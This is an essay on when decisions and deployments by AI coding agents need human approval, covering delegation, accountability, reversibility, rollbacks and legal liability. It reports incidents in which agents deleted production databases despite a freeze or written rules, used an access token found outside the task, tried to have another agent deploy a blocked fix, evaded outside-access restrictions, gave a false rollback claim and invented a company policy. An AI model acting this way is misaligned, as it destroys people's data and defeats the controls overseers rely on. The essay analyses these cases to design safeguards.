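People can still delegate decisions to agents, but the reasons for keeping a decision with a person limit who can delegate and how much. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), offers the rule of thumb that a user should not be able to give an agent greater permissions than the user has. IMDA adds that an agent's authority should generally be narrow, limited in time and non-transferable, and that organisations should record each delegation clearly. Under the rule of thumb, a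 website manager can let an agent choose the layout of the refund page, but she cannot let it set the refund limit if she has no right to set that limit herself.

Software can only partly enforce this, because people often have technical access to things they have no authority to change. The website manager may well have a password that lets her edit the file containing the refund limit. An agent using her access could then change the limit without breaking any technical rule, even though neither of them has the authority to.

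Better agents affect this argument indirectly at most. A record of good decisions by agents gives the head of finance a reason to delegate more, but she or someone above her still has to delegate. The owners could in principle delegate every decision to agents. Authority would then be a reason to keep only the decision to delegate with a person, and keeping any others would need a different reason.

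### Accountability

An accountable person can explain a decision, accept the consequences and make sure the organisation repairs any harm. In *The Final Bottleneck*, the programmer Ronacher (2026) argues that non-sentient machines will never be able to carry responsibility. He reasons that as long as people answer for software, they need to understand what agents produce, which limits how fast a company can release it. He fears a process in which agents turn customers' complaints directly into code, other agents review the code overnight, and people approve it in the morning without really examining it.

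Ronacher also writes that accountability for software could perhaps move upwards, as it did when factories took over weaving, although it isn't clear how. The factory, rather than the individual weaver, became responsible for a bad piece of cloth and replaced it. The comparison suggests that this works only when a replacement makes up for most of the customer's loss. A new piece of cloth did that, and fixing a broken refund button would do it about as well, but a company that leaks customers' bank details can't make up for the leak with a replacement.

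Accountability means little unless the person who answers for a system has some control over it. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define that control through two conditions. They wrote mainly about autonomous weapons, where the stakes are far higher than in most software, but intended the conditions to apply more widely.

Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts on which those reasons depend. One example of failure is an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting the snow in most of the wolf pictures. An agent could fail similarly if a manager told it to reduce complaints about refunds and it made the complaint form harder to find. Complaints would fall, but the manager's reason for wanting fewer would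 not have influenced what the agent did.

The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. It is not enough for two people to meet one requirement each. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will take responsibility, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. This would be a responsibility gap, which Veluwenkamp (2022) defines in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible.

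The shop could easily create the same gap. The code owner understands how the refund page works but thinks somebody else is responsible for the refund limit. The head of finance knows she is responsible for refunds but assumes the agent checked the limit against company policy. As a result, nobody both understands the change and expects to answer for it.

A company might require a named person to approve every change so that someone is accountable for it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, gives a strong reason to doubt that this works. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the nearest human operator in an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the technology's reputation, even if that person had little control over what happened.

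One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off backup pumps, and early headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Another case is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. The local police chief nevertheless suggested that Uber was probably not at fault, and the safety driver, who had been looking down, faced possible criminal charges when Elish wrote.

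Elish does not claim that operators always take undeserved blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press and plaintiffs blamed the machine or its manufacturer. The technician had no way of knowing that anything was wrong, and investigators had spent months on the causes before the public heard about the accidents. A few well-known accidents can't show how often operators are wrongly blamed, but they do show that having a person in the process doesn't guarantee that the right person will be held responsible.

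An engineer who approves 60 agent-written changes a day is in a similar position to those operators. Somebody else decided how many changes she would receive and how long she would have for each, but if one causes an outage, the company can blame her for approving it. Accountability is therefore a poor reason to add an approval gate unless the approver has the time, knowledge and power to refuse a change. Where she lacks them, the manager who designed the process has more control over the outcome, so he or she is the better person to answer for it.

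### Deciding each case, or setting the rule

If a manager can answer for a process, perhaps nobody needs to decide each case. Scholars of autonomous weapons have debated the same question. Asaro holds that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Roorda argues that people can keep control without an operator at that stage if commanders followed a proper procedure, such as NATO's, when they planned the attack and chose the weapon.

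Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a person can control an outcome from a distance. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, yet we hold the driver responsible because of the earlier choice to drink and drive. But they do not think following today's procedures is enough, because a commander can complete every step without understanding what the weapon will do.

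In software, this means that a person can be accountable for thousands of decisions by setting the rule behind them, provided they understand how the software will apply it. The head of finance can set a 30-day limit and let the software handle each request, just as a person can approve a rollback procedure months before a script uses it. She also needs to find out how the rule works in practice and be able to change it, because otherwise she would be accountable for results she could neither see nor influence.

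Setting the rule is not enough when a case arises that its author did not foresee, such as a customer who asks for a refund on day 31 because the parcel spent a month at the wrong address. It is also not enough when the harm would be serious and irreparable, because a person who learns about it afterwards can no longer prevent it. If an agent asks for approval after it has taken an irreversible action, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls the request notification rather than control. *AI Agents Under EU Law* includes deploying code to live systems among the actions for which later review may be insufficient, if the irreversible effects would leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Software that calculates drug doses could meet that condition, though a refund page rarely would.

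A mistake in a rule recurs every time the software applies it, whereas a person who decides one case wrongly has made one mistake. A company that stops reviewing individual decisions should therefore spend some of the time it saves examining the rule.

### One-way doors and official guidance

Managers sorted decisions by reversibility long before coding agents existed. The best-known version comes from Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, who warned large companies against using one process for every decision in a shareholder letter quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos shares thoughts on corporate culture, decision-making and failure* (2016). He defined "Type 1" decisions as consequential and irreversible, or nearly so, and compared them to one-way doors. His letter of the following year, Amazon's *Jeff, what does Day 2 look like?*, recommends a lightweight process for reversible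 decisions, because a company can recover from getting them wrong. A later Amazon letter by his successor, Andy Jassy, describes the distinction as a long-held philosophy.

Bezos was advising people on how carefully to decide, so he did not need to consider who was entitled to decide. His distinction mostly concerns *L*, which makes it useful for the expected-loss test but not very useful for settling who has authority. The shop can change its refund limit tomorrow, so the limit is a two-way door for most purposes, but that does not give an agent or a website manager the right to choose it.

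Rules for agents often use reversibility more strictly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an agent ask a person whenever its chance of success falls below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a spending limit. Under this rule, an agent would need permission to email a routine receipt, because nobody can unsend an email. Bezos would also require the decision to be consequential. Software can apply the stricter rule more easily because it doesn't need to estimate *L*. However, the rule doesn't account for reach, so a confident agent could make a free, reversible change that affected every customer at once without asking.

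IMDA's framework for agents covers more of the relevant factors. Singapore announced it in January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026), and IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework treats risk as a function of likelihood and impact, which correspond to *p* and *L*. Complex tasks and greater autonomy increase the likelihood of harm. Access to sensitive data and permission to modify records are among the factors that increase its impact.

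IMDA's account of reversibility is also more useful for software than the door metaphor. IMDA notes that a change may be difficult to reverse if it triggers further obligations, such as a contract or a sale. A company can restore the old text on a web page in seconds, but it is still bound by any sale it has already made.

People cannot continuously oversee every agent at scale, so IMDA recommends requiring human approval at significant checkpoints. Its examples include irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and actions that may make the organisation liable. The liability example concerns who answers for the outcome, which likelihood and impact alone would not cover. Under IMDA's framework, organisations and the people who oversee agents remain accountable for what the agents do.

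The framework's formula has no equivalent of *d* or *c*, so a company could use it to identify a serious risk and then assign a reviewer who is unlikely to catch anything. One of IMDA's case studies partly fills this gap. Dayos, a company that sells AI automation, scored each type of request to its IT department on severity, reversibility, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It then divided the requests into three tiers:

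| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | password resets, access requests | act without an engineer, with biweekly audits of a sample |
| 30% | corrections to links between systems | diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | production deployments, security changes | nothing |

Dayos says it will reconsider some of the actions banned in the last tier as safeguards improve, which makes sense if it banned them because of expected loss. The scheme shows less clearly who has the authority to decide. An access request may be easy to reverse, but the agent can handle it properly only if someone entitled to do so has already decided which employees may see which systems. The case study is the company's own account and gives no error rates for any tier.

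### The refund page, part by part

The shop's single pull request contains four changes, and the four arguments give a different answer for each.

The layout needs the least attention. With the same *p* and *d* as before, if a bad layout would cost $2,000 before somebody rolled it back, a review is worth about $3. The website manager is entitled to choose where the button goes and is accountable for the choice, so she can leave the decision to the agent. An employee who knows where customers usually get lost could help, but the agent should ask that employee while it is still designing the page.

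Expected loss is the main reason to involve a person in the database change. A fault could damage the record of every order, and rolling back the page would not restore those records. If the loss would be $200,000, the shop should be willing to spend $300 on a review by an engineer who knows the database. She may also know that the warehouse runs a report from the same records every night. With enough evidence that agents make such changes safely, the shop could stop reviewing each one, though a person would still have to authorise that policy and answer for it.

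Someone in finance knows whether the shop can pay within five days, as the sentence promises, and whoever makes that promise must have the authority to do so. Both points are separate from the quality of the code. The shop can delete the sentence at any time, but customers who have already read it may be relying on it.

The eligibility rule shows why the choice of reviewer matters. If the specification has the wrong limit, a code owner who compares the code with the specification will find that they match. Her *d* for this error is close to zero, so paying her to look for it would be a waste, however large the loss. The head of finance might spot the error immediately. She also has the authority to set the limit and is the natural person to answer for its effects. Without opening the pull request, she could settle the limit in a short conversation before the agent writes any code and decide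 who will handle exceptions such as damaged parcels.

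## Deployments to running systems

The refund page reaches customers through a pull request, a merge and a deployment command, and the shop can require approval at each step. An agent with the right password could bypass all of these approvals. For example, it could delete every order with one command to the live database, and a code owner would have no new code to review. A company deciding who approves what should therefore define a deployment as any act that changes what a running production system does or what data it holds.

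Under that definition, a deployment at the shop can take four forms:

- A code deployment replaces the program that customers are using, for example with a version that has a refund page.
- A configuration change alters a setting that the program reads while it runs, such as the refund limit. It often takes effect everywhere within seconds.
- A data change rewrites or deletes what the system has stored, such as the orders.
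- An emergency repair can involve any of these, but people or agents make it in a hurry while something is broken.

### What makes a deployment reversible

A gradual rollout reveals a fault in time only if enough customers use the new version. Suppose the shop receives 200 refund requests a day and a fault causes one refund in 50 to be paid twice. If 1% of customers see the new page, it handles two requests a day, and the first double payment comes after 25 days on average. At 10% of customers, it comes after two and a half days. A company with 200,000 requests a day would make its first double payment after about 36 minutes on average, even at 1%. Small companies therefore get less warning from a gradual rollout, and they may widen it before the fault has appeared.

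A feature switch lets the shop turn the refund page off without deploying anything. This is usually the fastest remedy if somebody has tested the shop with the switch off. It prevents further harm but doesn't reverse the harm already done. Flipping the switch is also a configuration change, which normally reaches every customer at once.

An automatic rollback works only if the problem affects the measure that triggers it. A page that pays people twice may produce no errors, so a script that monitors the error rate would leave it running. Monitoring the money paid out per hour could catch the problem.

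A backup is a copy of data from which a company can rebuild a database. It protects the data only if it survives the event that destroys the original, is recent enough to be useful, and works when somebody tries to restore it. The only way to be confident that restoring will work is to do it regularly.

### Why old code does not bring back old data

Suppose the two employees who answer a shop's refund emails type notes into each order, such as "refunded" or "half refunded, box damaged". On Monday, an agent deploys a change that converts every note to "yes" or "no" and deletes the original, so both of these notes become "yes". On Wednesday, the shop discovers that it needs to know who received only half and rolls back the code, but this does not restore the deleted notes.

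The rollback restores the old code within a minute, but it cannot restore the notes, because nobody can tell from a "yes" which of the two notes it replaced. It might also break the order page, because the old program looks for a notes field that no longer exists. Replit, which sells a platform for building software with an agent, warns in its documentation about database changes that existing code cannot work with.

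The shop could restore Monday's backup along with Monday's code. Neon, a database company, describes a rollback of this kind that it built with Replit. The rollback first opens a temporary copy where the user can see the app as it was, with matching code and data. But if the shop takes 300 orders a day, going back to Monday would erase about 600 orders that customers have placed since. Somebody would have to choose whether to lose the notes, lose the orders, or merge the two sets of records by hand. Replit treats a restore as a change to live data and limits it to people who can already edit the database.

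Engineers can avoid most of this by dividing the change into steps. The agent adds the yes-or-no field and leaves the notes alone. For a few weeks the program fills in both fields, so either version of the code can run. Someone deletes the notes only after nobody has needed them for some time. Every step except the deletion is easy to reverse, so a person who wants to examine one step closely can choose the deletion.

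### Access that nobody meant to give

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was using Replit's agent to build an app for SaaStr, his community for software companies. He had declared a freeze on all changes. According to Fortune (2025), the agent still deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. According to SaaStr, he had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters.

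Lemkin had not approved the deletion, but the agent's access allowed it. At the time, Replit apps used a single database for testing and for real customers, so any agent doing ordinary development work could also alter live data. Lemkin had not realised this. After eleven strict instructions, a stricter one would probably have made little difference, but a separate development database would have kept the deletion away from customers' records. Within days, Replit announced separate databases and a mode in which the agent can only plan. SaaStr doubts that this mode amounts to an enforceable freeze.

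The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he then recovered the data himself. That mistake is a reason to be careful with the agent's much-quoted statement that it had panicked. A language model produced both statements, and neither is good evidence of what happened inside the system. During an outage, people need a source of information about backups other than the agent that caused the outage.

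The best-documented case of 2026 involved PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use for bookings and payments. Both PocketOS and its hosting company have given detailed accounts of it. On 24 April, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in staging when it found login details that did not match. Crane recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent decided to solve the problem by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database. It found an access token, which works like a password for programs, in a file unrelated to its task, and used it to delete the volume, which held PocketOS's production database, in nine seconds.

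Crane, who founded PocketOS, had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could delete anything. Crane maintains that every token from Railway, the company that hosted the database, had full powers. Abdelwahab, who gives Railway's view in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, lists three narrower kinds of access but concedes that the setup process did not make the right choice obvious. By either account, the agent had far more authority than anyone had intended.

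Nobody had approved the deletion, and the agent's written rules prohibited destructive commands on the code repository unless the user asked for them. There was no pull request, so no reviewer had a chance to refuse the change. The sample script in Anthropic's playbook would have let the command through because the command contained neither "deploy" nor "production". A token that worked only for web addresses would have prevented the deletion.

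A delay before deletion would also have helped. Railway kept a volume for 48 hours if a customer deleted it through the website, but deleted it at once if the instruction came from a program, even though programs can act much faster than people. In Railway's *Postgress volume lost* (2026), an employee explained this difference to another customer who lost data on 13 April.

PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, rental companies had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Some newer clients no longer had accounts in the restored database, but the payment company Stripe, whose records the restore did not affect, was still billing them. Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026)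 that it now applies the 48-hour delay to deletions by programs as well.

Crane wants a stricter safeguard that requires a confirmation an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to a person. A person would then have to confirm every deletion (human in the loop), whereas Railway's delay gives people two days to notice a deletion and undo it (human on the loop). The delay takes less human effort and protects the data about as well when somebody is paying attention, but it does not keep the service running, so the rental companies would still have had no bookings until a person pressed undo.

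### When a person let the command run

Confirmation would not have prevented the loss of the course platform database that alexeyondata describes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. In February 2026 he was using Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that creates and removes servers and databases based on a file listing what already exists. He had changed computers and left that file behind, so Terraform began creating duplicates of everything. He stopped it and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates.

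While the agent worked, he copied the old file across so that it could compare the two sets. The agent replaced the current file with the old one, and he didn't notice. It then proposed to finish the job with Terraform's "destroy" command, since Terraform had created the duplicates. This seemed logical to him, and he let it run. But the file now in place described the live platform, so the command deleted the platform, including a database with two and a half years of students' work and all the backups he could see. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, found a copy on its side and restored it 24 hours later.

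He had seen the command and understood in general what it did, but he did not have a list of what it would delete that night. The word "destroy" looked the same whether the command would delete six duplicates or the whole platform. The agent had also advised him to keep his two projects separate, but he declined, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

He now reads each plan and runs the commands himself. His other precautions depend less on his attention. He turned on deletion protection, which prevents a database from being deleted until someone turns the protection off, and he keeps backups that Terraform does not manage. Every night, a script restores the latest backup to a new database and checks that the database is readable.

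People had also allowed an agent to act in the 13-hour AWS interruption of December 2025, though how much they allowed is less clear. The Financial Times reported that engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a system that customers used, and that Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, citing the newspaper, adds that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who used them. The engineers did not need the second person's approval that was normally required, and a senior employee said they had let the agent resolve the issue without intervening.

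Amazon blames user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and says the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It describes the event as brief and extremely limited, saying that a single service for tracking cloud costs failed in one of 39 regions and that no customer enquired about it. An AWS spokesperson told Reuters that the event interrupted one feature, not AWS generally. Amazon told the Financial Times that by default Kiro asks for authorisation before every action, and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

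The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. Overly broad permissions made the deletion possible, and according to the newspaper, the agent chose to carry it out. Amazon doesn't dispute that the agent made this choice, only how much it mattered. The Decoder finds it telling that Amazon added safeguards only after the deletion, but a company would do the same after a human mistake. One of those safeguards, mandatory review by a colleague before anyone gets production access, would have helped if the colleague had noticed the excessive permissions, but perhaps not otherwise.

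### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

In March 2026 the Financial Times reported a stricter rule for Amazon's shopping site, which would require a senior engineer to sign off on every AI-assisted change by junior and mid-level engineers (The Decoder, *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*). The site had just had four serious incidents in a week, one of which kept shoppers from the checkout for six hours. According to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), an internal document originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a run of incidents, but somebody removed the reference before the meeting about the incidents.

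Amazon denies most of this. It says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, that none involved AI-written code, and that reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI are false. It also told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers do not need senior sign-off on AI-assisted changes. In the incident that did involve AI tools, an engineer followed bad advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Last Week in AWS, a newsletter about Amazon's cloud business, gives little weight to the distinction between writing bad code and giving bad advice.

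It is therefore unclear whether the sign-off rule ever applied. The evidence for a broader measure is stronger. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that senior vice president Dave Treadwell told staff that there would be temporary "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the shopping site, about 335 systems that can directly affect customers. Treadwell's document and Amazon's denial could both be accurate if the friction applied to changes to important systems regardless of whether a person or an AI wrote them.

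Basing sign-off on the affected system would be more sensible than basing it on AI use, because it avoids two problems. A sign-off for AI-assisted changes depends on engineers reporting how they used AI, and someone who had only read bad advice from it might not think to mention it. It would also send a junior engineer's AI-written spelling correction to a senior colleague while letting a senior engineer's risky change through.

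Research from before coding agents gives some reason to doubt that outside approval prevents failures. In *Accelerate* (2018), Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim analysed more than 23,000 responses from four years of surveys, which DORA still runs. Teams that needed outside approval, such as from a manager or a change board, deployed less often, took longer to deliver changes and restore service, and had no fewer failed changes than other teams. Teams whose members reviewed one another's work, or that had no approval process, performed better. DORA's 2019 report found that organisations with heavyweight approval processes were 2.6 times as likely to be among the low performers.

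Like DORA's newer findings, these are self-reported correlations. Companies may add approvals because they have many outages, which could hide a real benefit of approval. A failure rate also counts a broken button and a deleted database as one failure each, so it can't show whether outside approval prevents rare disasters. The changes studied were also written by people. DORA's later finding that teams using more AI report more instability is a reason to repeat the research, but it doesn't show that outside approvers would catch the additional faults.

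The older findings are evidence against approval by a distant board more than against approval by a knowledgeable colleague. Review by a senior engineer on the same team is closer to the peer review that did well in the surveys, if she has time to read what she approves. If a few senior engineers had to approve every AI-assisted change made by everyone below them, they would face the same queue as the reviewers He and colleagues studied.

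### An outage caused by ordinary automation

AWS had a much larger outage on 19 and 20 October 2025, and its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to a defect in conventional automation. The faulty system maintains the directory that other computers use to find DynamoDB, a database service that many other services depend on. One program, the Planner, regularly writes a new plan for the directory, and three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans.

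The failure needed unlucky timing:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, then ran into unusual delays.
2. A second Enactor applied a much newer plan and started to delete outdated ones.
3. The slow Enactor, relying on its earlier check, replaced the newer plan with its old one.
4. The second Enactor's clean-up deleted that old plan, which was now in use.

This removed every address for DynamoDB in AWS's Northern Virginia region and left the directory in a state that no Enactor could repair. Engineers identified the source within 50 minutes and restored the directory in just over two and a half hours, but knock-on failures in other services lasted until the following afternoon.

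A person approving each plan probably would not have prevented this. Services like DynamoDB maintain hundreds of thousands of directory records, which change constantly. A reviewer might well have approved the old plan, because it was correct when the Planner wrote it. The system needed to repeat its check at the moment it acted, and to refuse to delete any plan in use. Human approvals can go out of date in the same way. alexeyondata agreed to delete some duplicates, but the file listed different things by the time the command ran.

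People had to stop the automation. Engineers repaired the directory by hand. Later that morning, they switched off another automatic system that was taking working equipment out of service because its health checks kept giving contradictory results. AWS then disabled the Planner and Enactor worldwide until it could add protections. It also decided to cap how much capacity one part of the system can remove at once, which limits the damage from a wrong decision even if nobody is watching.

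The October outage suggests that harm depends mainly on how much a system may do unattended, whether or not it uses AI. It affected far more customers than the Kiro incident because the automation controlled something far more important. But AI agents add a difficulty because they can look for access they weren't given. PocketOS's agent searched other files for a password, whereas an Enactor can do only what its programmers gave it the means to do. A company using agents therefore has to limit the access they could find as well as the access it gives them.

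### Diagnosis without deployment

Anthropic set such limits on its incident-response agent but overlooked a route around them. When an alert fires, the agent reads the production logs, looks for the cause, writes the incident report and sometimes drafts a fix. It has no permission to deploy the fix, which has to go through a separate agent and a human reviewer. After a model upgrade, the agent asked a second agent over chat to push its fix, but the human review gate caught the attempt.

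If agent A can instruct agent B, and B can deploy, then A can in effect deploy too. Permission to post in chat, combined with another agent's permission to write code, can therefore let the first agent start a change to production, even though each permission looks harmless by itself. Clinton says he learned this from a bad experience. Anthropic did not respond by banning messages between agents. Clinton describes them as normal at the company today and recommends that agents use the same channels as people.

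The gate can keep customers waiting while someone reads the fix. For failures it has rehearsed, the company can avoid this delay by approving a procedure in advance, such as returning to yesterday's code. It can't do that for an improvised repair. During the October outage, the system that manages AWS's physical servers became so congested that it stopped making progress, and no established procedure covered this. The engineers tried several remedies, taking care not to cause further problems, before they slowed incoming work and restarted selected machines. An agent could usefully have suggested those steps, but letting it carry them out alone would have meant trusting an untested repair on a system that was already failing.

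### Which deployments need a person each time

By the expected-loss test, a person's time is best spent on the deployments that a company cannot undo or that affect everyone at once. For the rest, it is enough that somebody set the limits, receives the warnings and can stop the agent. At the shop, this would give roughly the following division:

| Change to the live system | Human involvement |
|---|---|
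| New code for a small share of customers, with stored data unaffected | a person sets the limits and can stop it |
| Turning off a feature or running a rehearsed rollback | a person approves the procedure in advance |
| Routine deletion of expired data, with a cap and a recoverable copy | a person sets the rule and the cap |
| A setting that takes effect for every customer at once | a person decides each time, unless the shop can introduce it gradually |
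| Any other change to the structure or contents of the live database | a person decides each time |
| An emergency repair that nobody has rehearsed | a person decides each time |
| Changes to backups, monitoring, deletion protection or an agent's permissions | a person decides each time |

The first three rows depend on the last, because an agent that can switch off the monitoring or delete the backups can turn a reversible deployment into an irreversible one. The agent should not hold a password that allows either, and the shop should search its files for forgotten passwords that do.

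Some deletions don't need a person's approval each time. Online shops delete abandoned baskets every night, and anyone asked to approve each request would soon stop reading them. A person could instead allow the agent to delete baskets older than 90 days, up to 1,000 a night, and keep a copy for a week. If a faulty date made every basket look old, the shop would lose at most 1,000 baskets a night and could restore them from the copy. The copy has to be kept for longer than the shop takes to notice a mistake, so 48 hours would be too short if the mistake happened on the Friday before a long weekend.

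Some of these decisions can pass to the agent as the evidence improves. If the shop restores its database successfully every night and can recover individual records without losing later orders, it could let an agent add a field without asking. Deleting the employees' notes would still need a person's approval, and a check immediately before the command runs should show that person which records it will affect.

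## Commitments to people outside the organisation

The shop can repair many faulty deployments by itself because it owns the code, the database and the backups, but it cannot take back a promise to a customer on its own. A customer who read that a refund would arrive within five days may already have ordered a replacement, expecting to pay for it with that money.

An external commitment is an act that someone outside the organisation may rely on. Once they have relied on it, the organisation can get out of it only by getting their consent, paying compensation or losing some of their trust. The organisation's intentions matter much less than their reliance. Customers usually can't tell a sentence an agent made up from one the head of finance wrote, so they will rely on both.

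| Act | How an outsider may rely on it | What undoing it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Contract or purchase | a supplier makes or ships the goods | the supplier's consent, or compensation |
| Refund | the customer spends the money | persuading the customer to pay it back |
| Support promise | the customer waits, travels or buys something | compensation, or an unhappy customer |
| Public statement | readers repeat it or act on it | a correction, which many of them will never see |
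| Published interface | other companies' programs depend on it | notice, and time to rewrite those programs |
| Message to the maintainers of other software | they spend time examining it | nothing returns the time |

Contracts, purchases and refunds have legal force. The other acts mostly bind an organisation in practice, because it would lose something by going back on them, though a support promise can also lead to an order to pay damages.

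The expected-loss test still applies to commitments defined this broadly. Somebody could rely on almost anything, even the colour of a button, but most disappointed outsiders lose very little.

### Behaviour that nobody promised

A published interface lets other companies' programs use a system directly, with documentation of what they can request and what they will get. Suppose the shop offers one to its suppliers, whose programs fetch a list of refunds on their goods. The documentation doesn't specify the order of the list, but the oldest refund has always come first, so one supplier's program treats the last entry as the newest and saves its number. The next time it fetches the list, it records only refunds with higher numbers.

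On Monday night an agent makes the list load faster, and the newest refund now comes first.

| Day | List the program receives | Refunds it records | Number it saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 101, 102, 103 | 101, 102, 103 | 103 |
| Tuesday | 105, 104, 103, 102, 101 | 105, 104 | 101 |
| Wednesday | 106, 105, 104, 103, 102, 101 | 106, 105, 104, 103, 102 | 101 |

By Wednesday, the supplier has recorded four refunds twice. The shop's tests pass and its documentation is still accurate, so a reviewer who checked the change against both would find nothing wrong.

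Engineers call this Hyrum's law, after the software engineer Hyrum Wright. With enough users, each observable behaviour of a system will have somebody who depends on it, whatever the documentation promises. If each supplier independently has a 1% chance of depending on the order of the list, changing that order has about a 5% chance of breaking somebody's program when the shop has five suppliers, and about a 95% chance when it has 300.

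Easier implementation probably makes such accidents more frequent, because agents can rewrite working code that people would have left alone. It also makes a good precaution practical. Before deploying the change, an agent can send a week of real requests to the old and new versions and list every difference in behaviour, documented or not. The person responsible for the interface then has to judge only those differences.

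### When software binds its owner

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law for American states from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, allows two "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no individual knew what the programs were doing or read the terms. An electronic agent is a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to messages without a person's review. Every state except New York has adopted the Act, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14* repeats the rule on contracts between electronic agents word for word.

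According to the commissioners' comments, the intention needed to make a contract comes from the programming and use of the machine, so the machine itself does not have to intend anything. If a company's computer orders goods whenever stock runs low, the order is the company's own act, just as if an employee had typed it. Human review may stop a bad purchase, but the order still binds the company if nobody reviews it.

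Under the Act, a customer who types 1,000 instead of 100 can sometimes cancel the order if the shop's software gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. The customer must report the error promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods and have had no benefit from them. A confirmation screen therefore protects the shop from such cancellations. The Act gives the shop no similar right to cancel a bad purchase made by its own AI agent. Mistakes by the shop's software fall under the general law of mistake and any relevant contract terms.

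How well these rules fit today's agents is debatable. The commissioners assumed that programs would stay within preset instructions, although they foresaw programs that learn and left the courts to interpret the definition accordingly. A company could argue that it never intended a discount its agent improvised, whereas a bookshop does intend the prices on its order form. The customer could reply that the company chose to use an agent that improvises, and that the commissioners based intention on using a program as well as on programming it. The customer's argument seems stronger, and a company would be unwise to rely on its own.

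A company can also owe money for a statement that never became part of a contract. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within a week. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline would not refund the difference.

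Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, said the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, a description often attributed to the airline itself. He called the argument "a remarkable submission" and reasoned that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. The airline also pointed out that the linked page was correct, but Rivers saw no reason why a customer should check one part of a website against another.

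He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, the difference between the price paid for the tickets and the bereavement fare. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

The decision is well known but narrow. Rivers found Air Canada negligent because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so a company that could prove careful testing might do better. The airline also relied on its contract terms but never produced them, so Rivers did not have to decide whether a disclaimer would have worked. In an email to other legal scholars, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. The lawyer Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, considers it an incremental step from earlier law, which dealt mainly with pre-programmed tools. The decision is weak authority for other courts, but the argument Rivers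 rejected, that a company is not responsible for its chatbot, would be hard to make anywhere.

### Three messages that outsiders acted on

In April 2025, users of the coding tool Cursor kept getting logged out when they switched devices. Those who asked customer support received an email from "Sam", an AI system, saying that Cursor was "designed to work with one device per subscription as a core security feature" (quoted in eWeek). The company had no such rule. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) describes reports of users cancelling their subscriptions before a co-founder, Michael Truell, corrected the email on Reddit and apologised. The company was investigating a bug as the cause of the logouts.

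The email involved no spending, so a spending limit would not have stopped it. Customers left because of it, and some may never have seen the correction.

People can also come to rely on a message that contains no promise or mistake. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model in limited internal use that was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had been told to post the results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. Instead, it got around restrictions on outside access and opened a public pull request on GitHub, as the contest's instructions specified.

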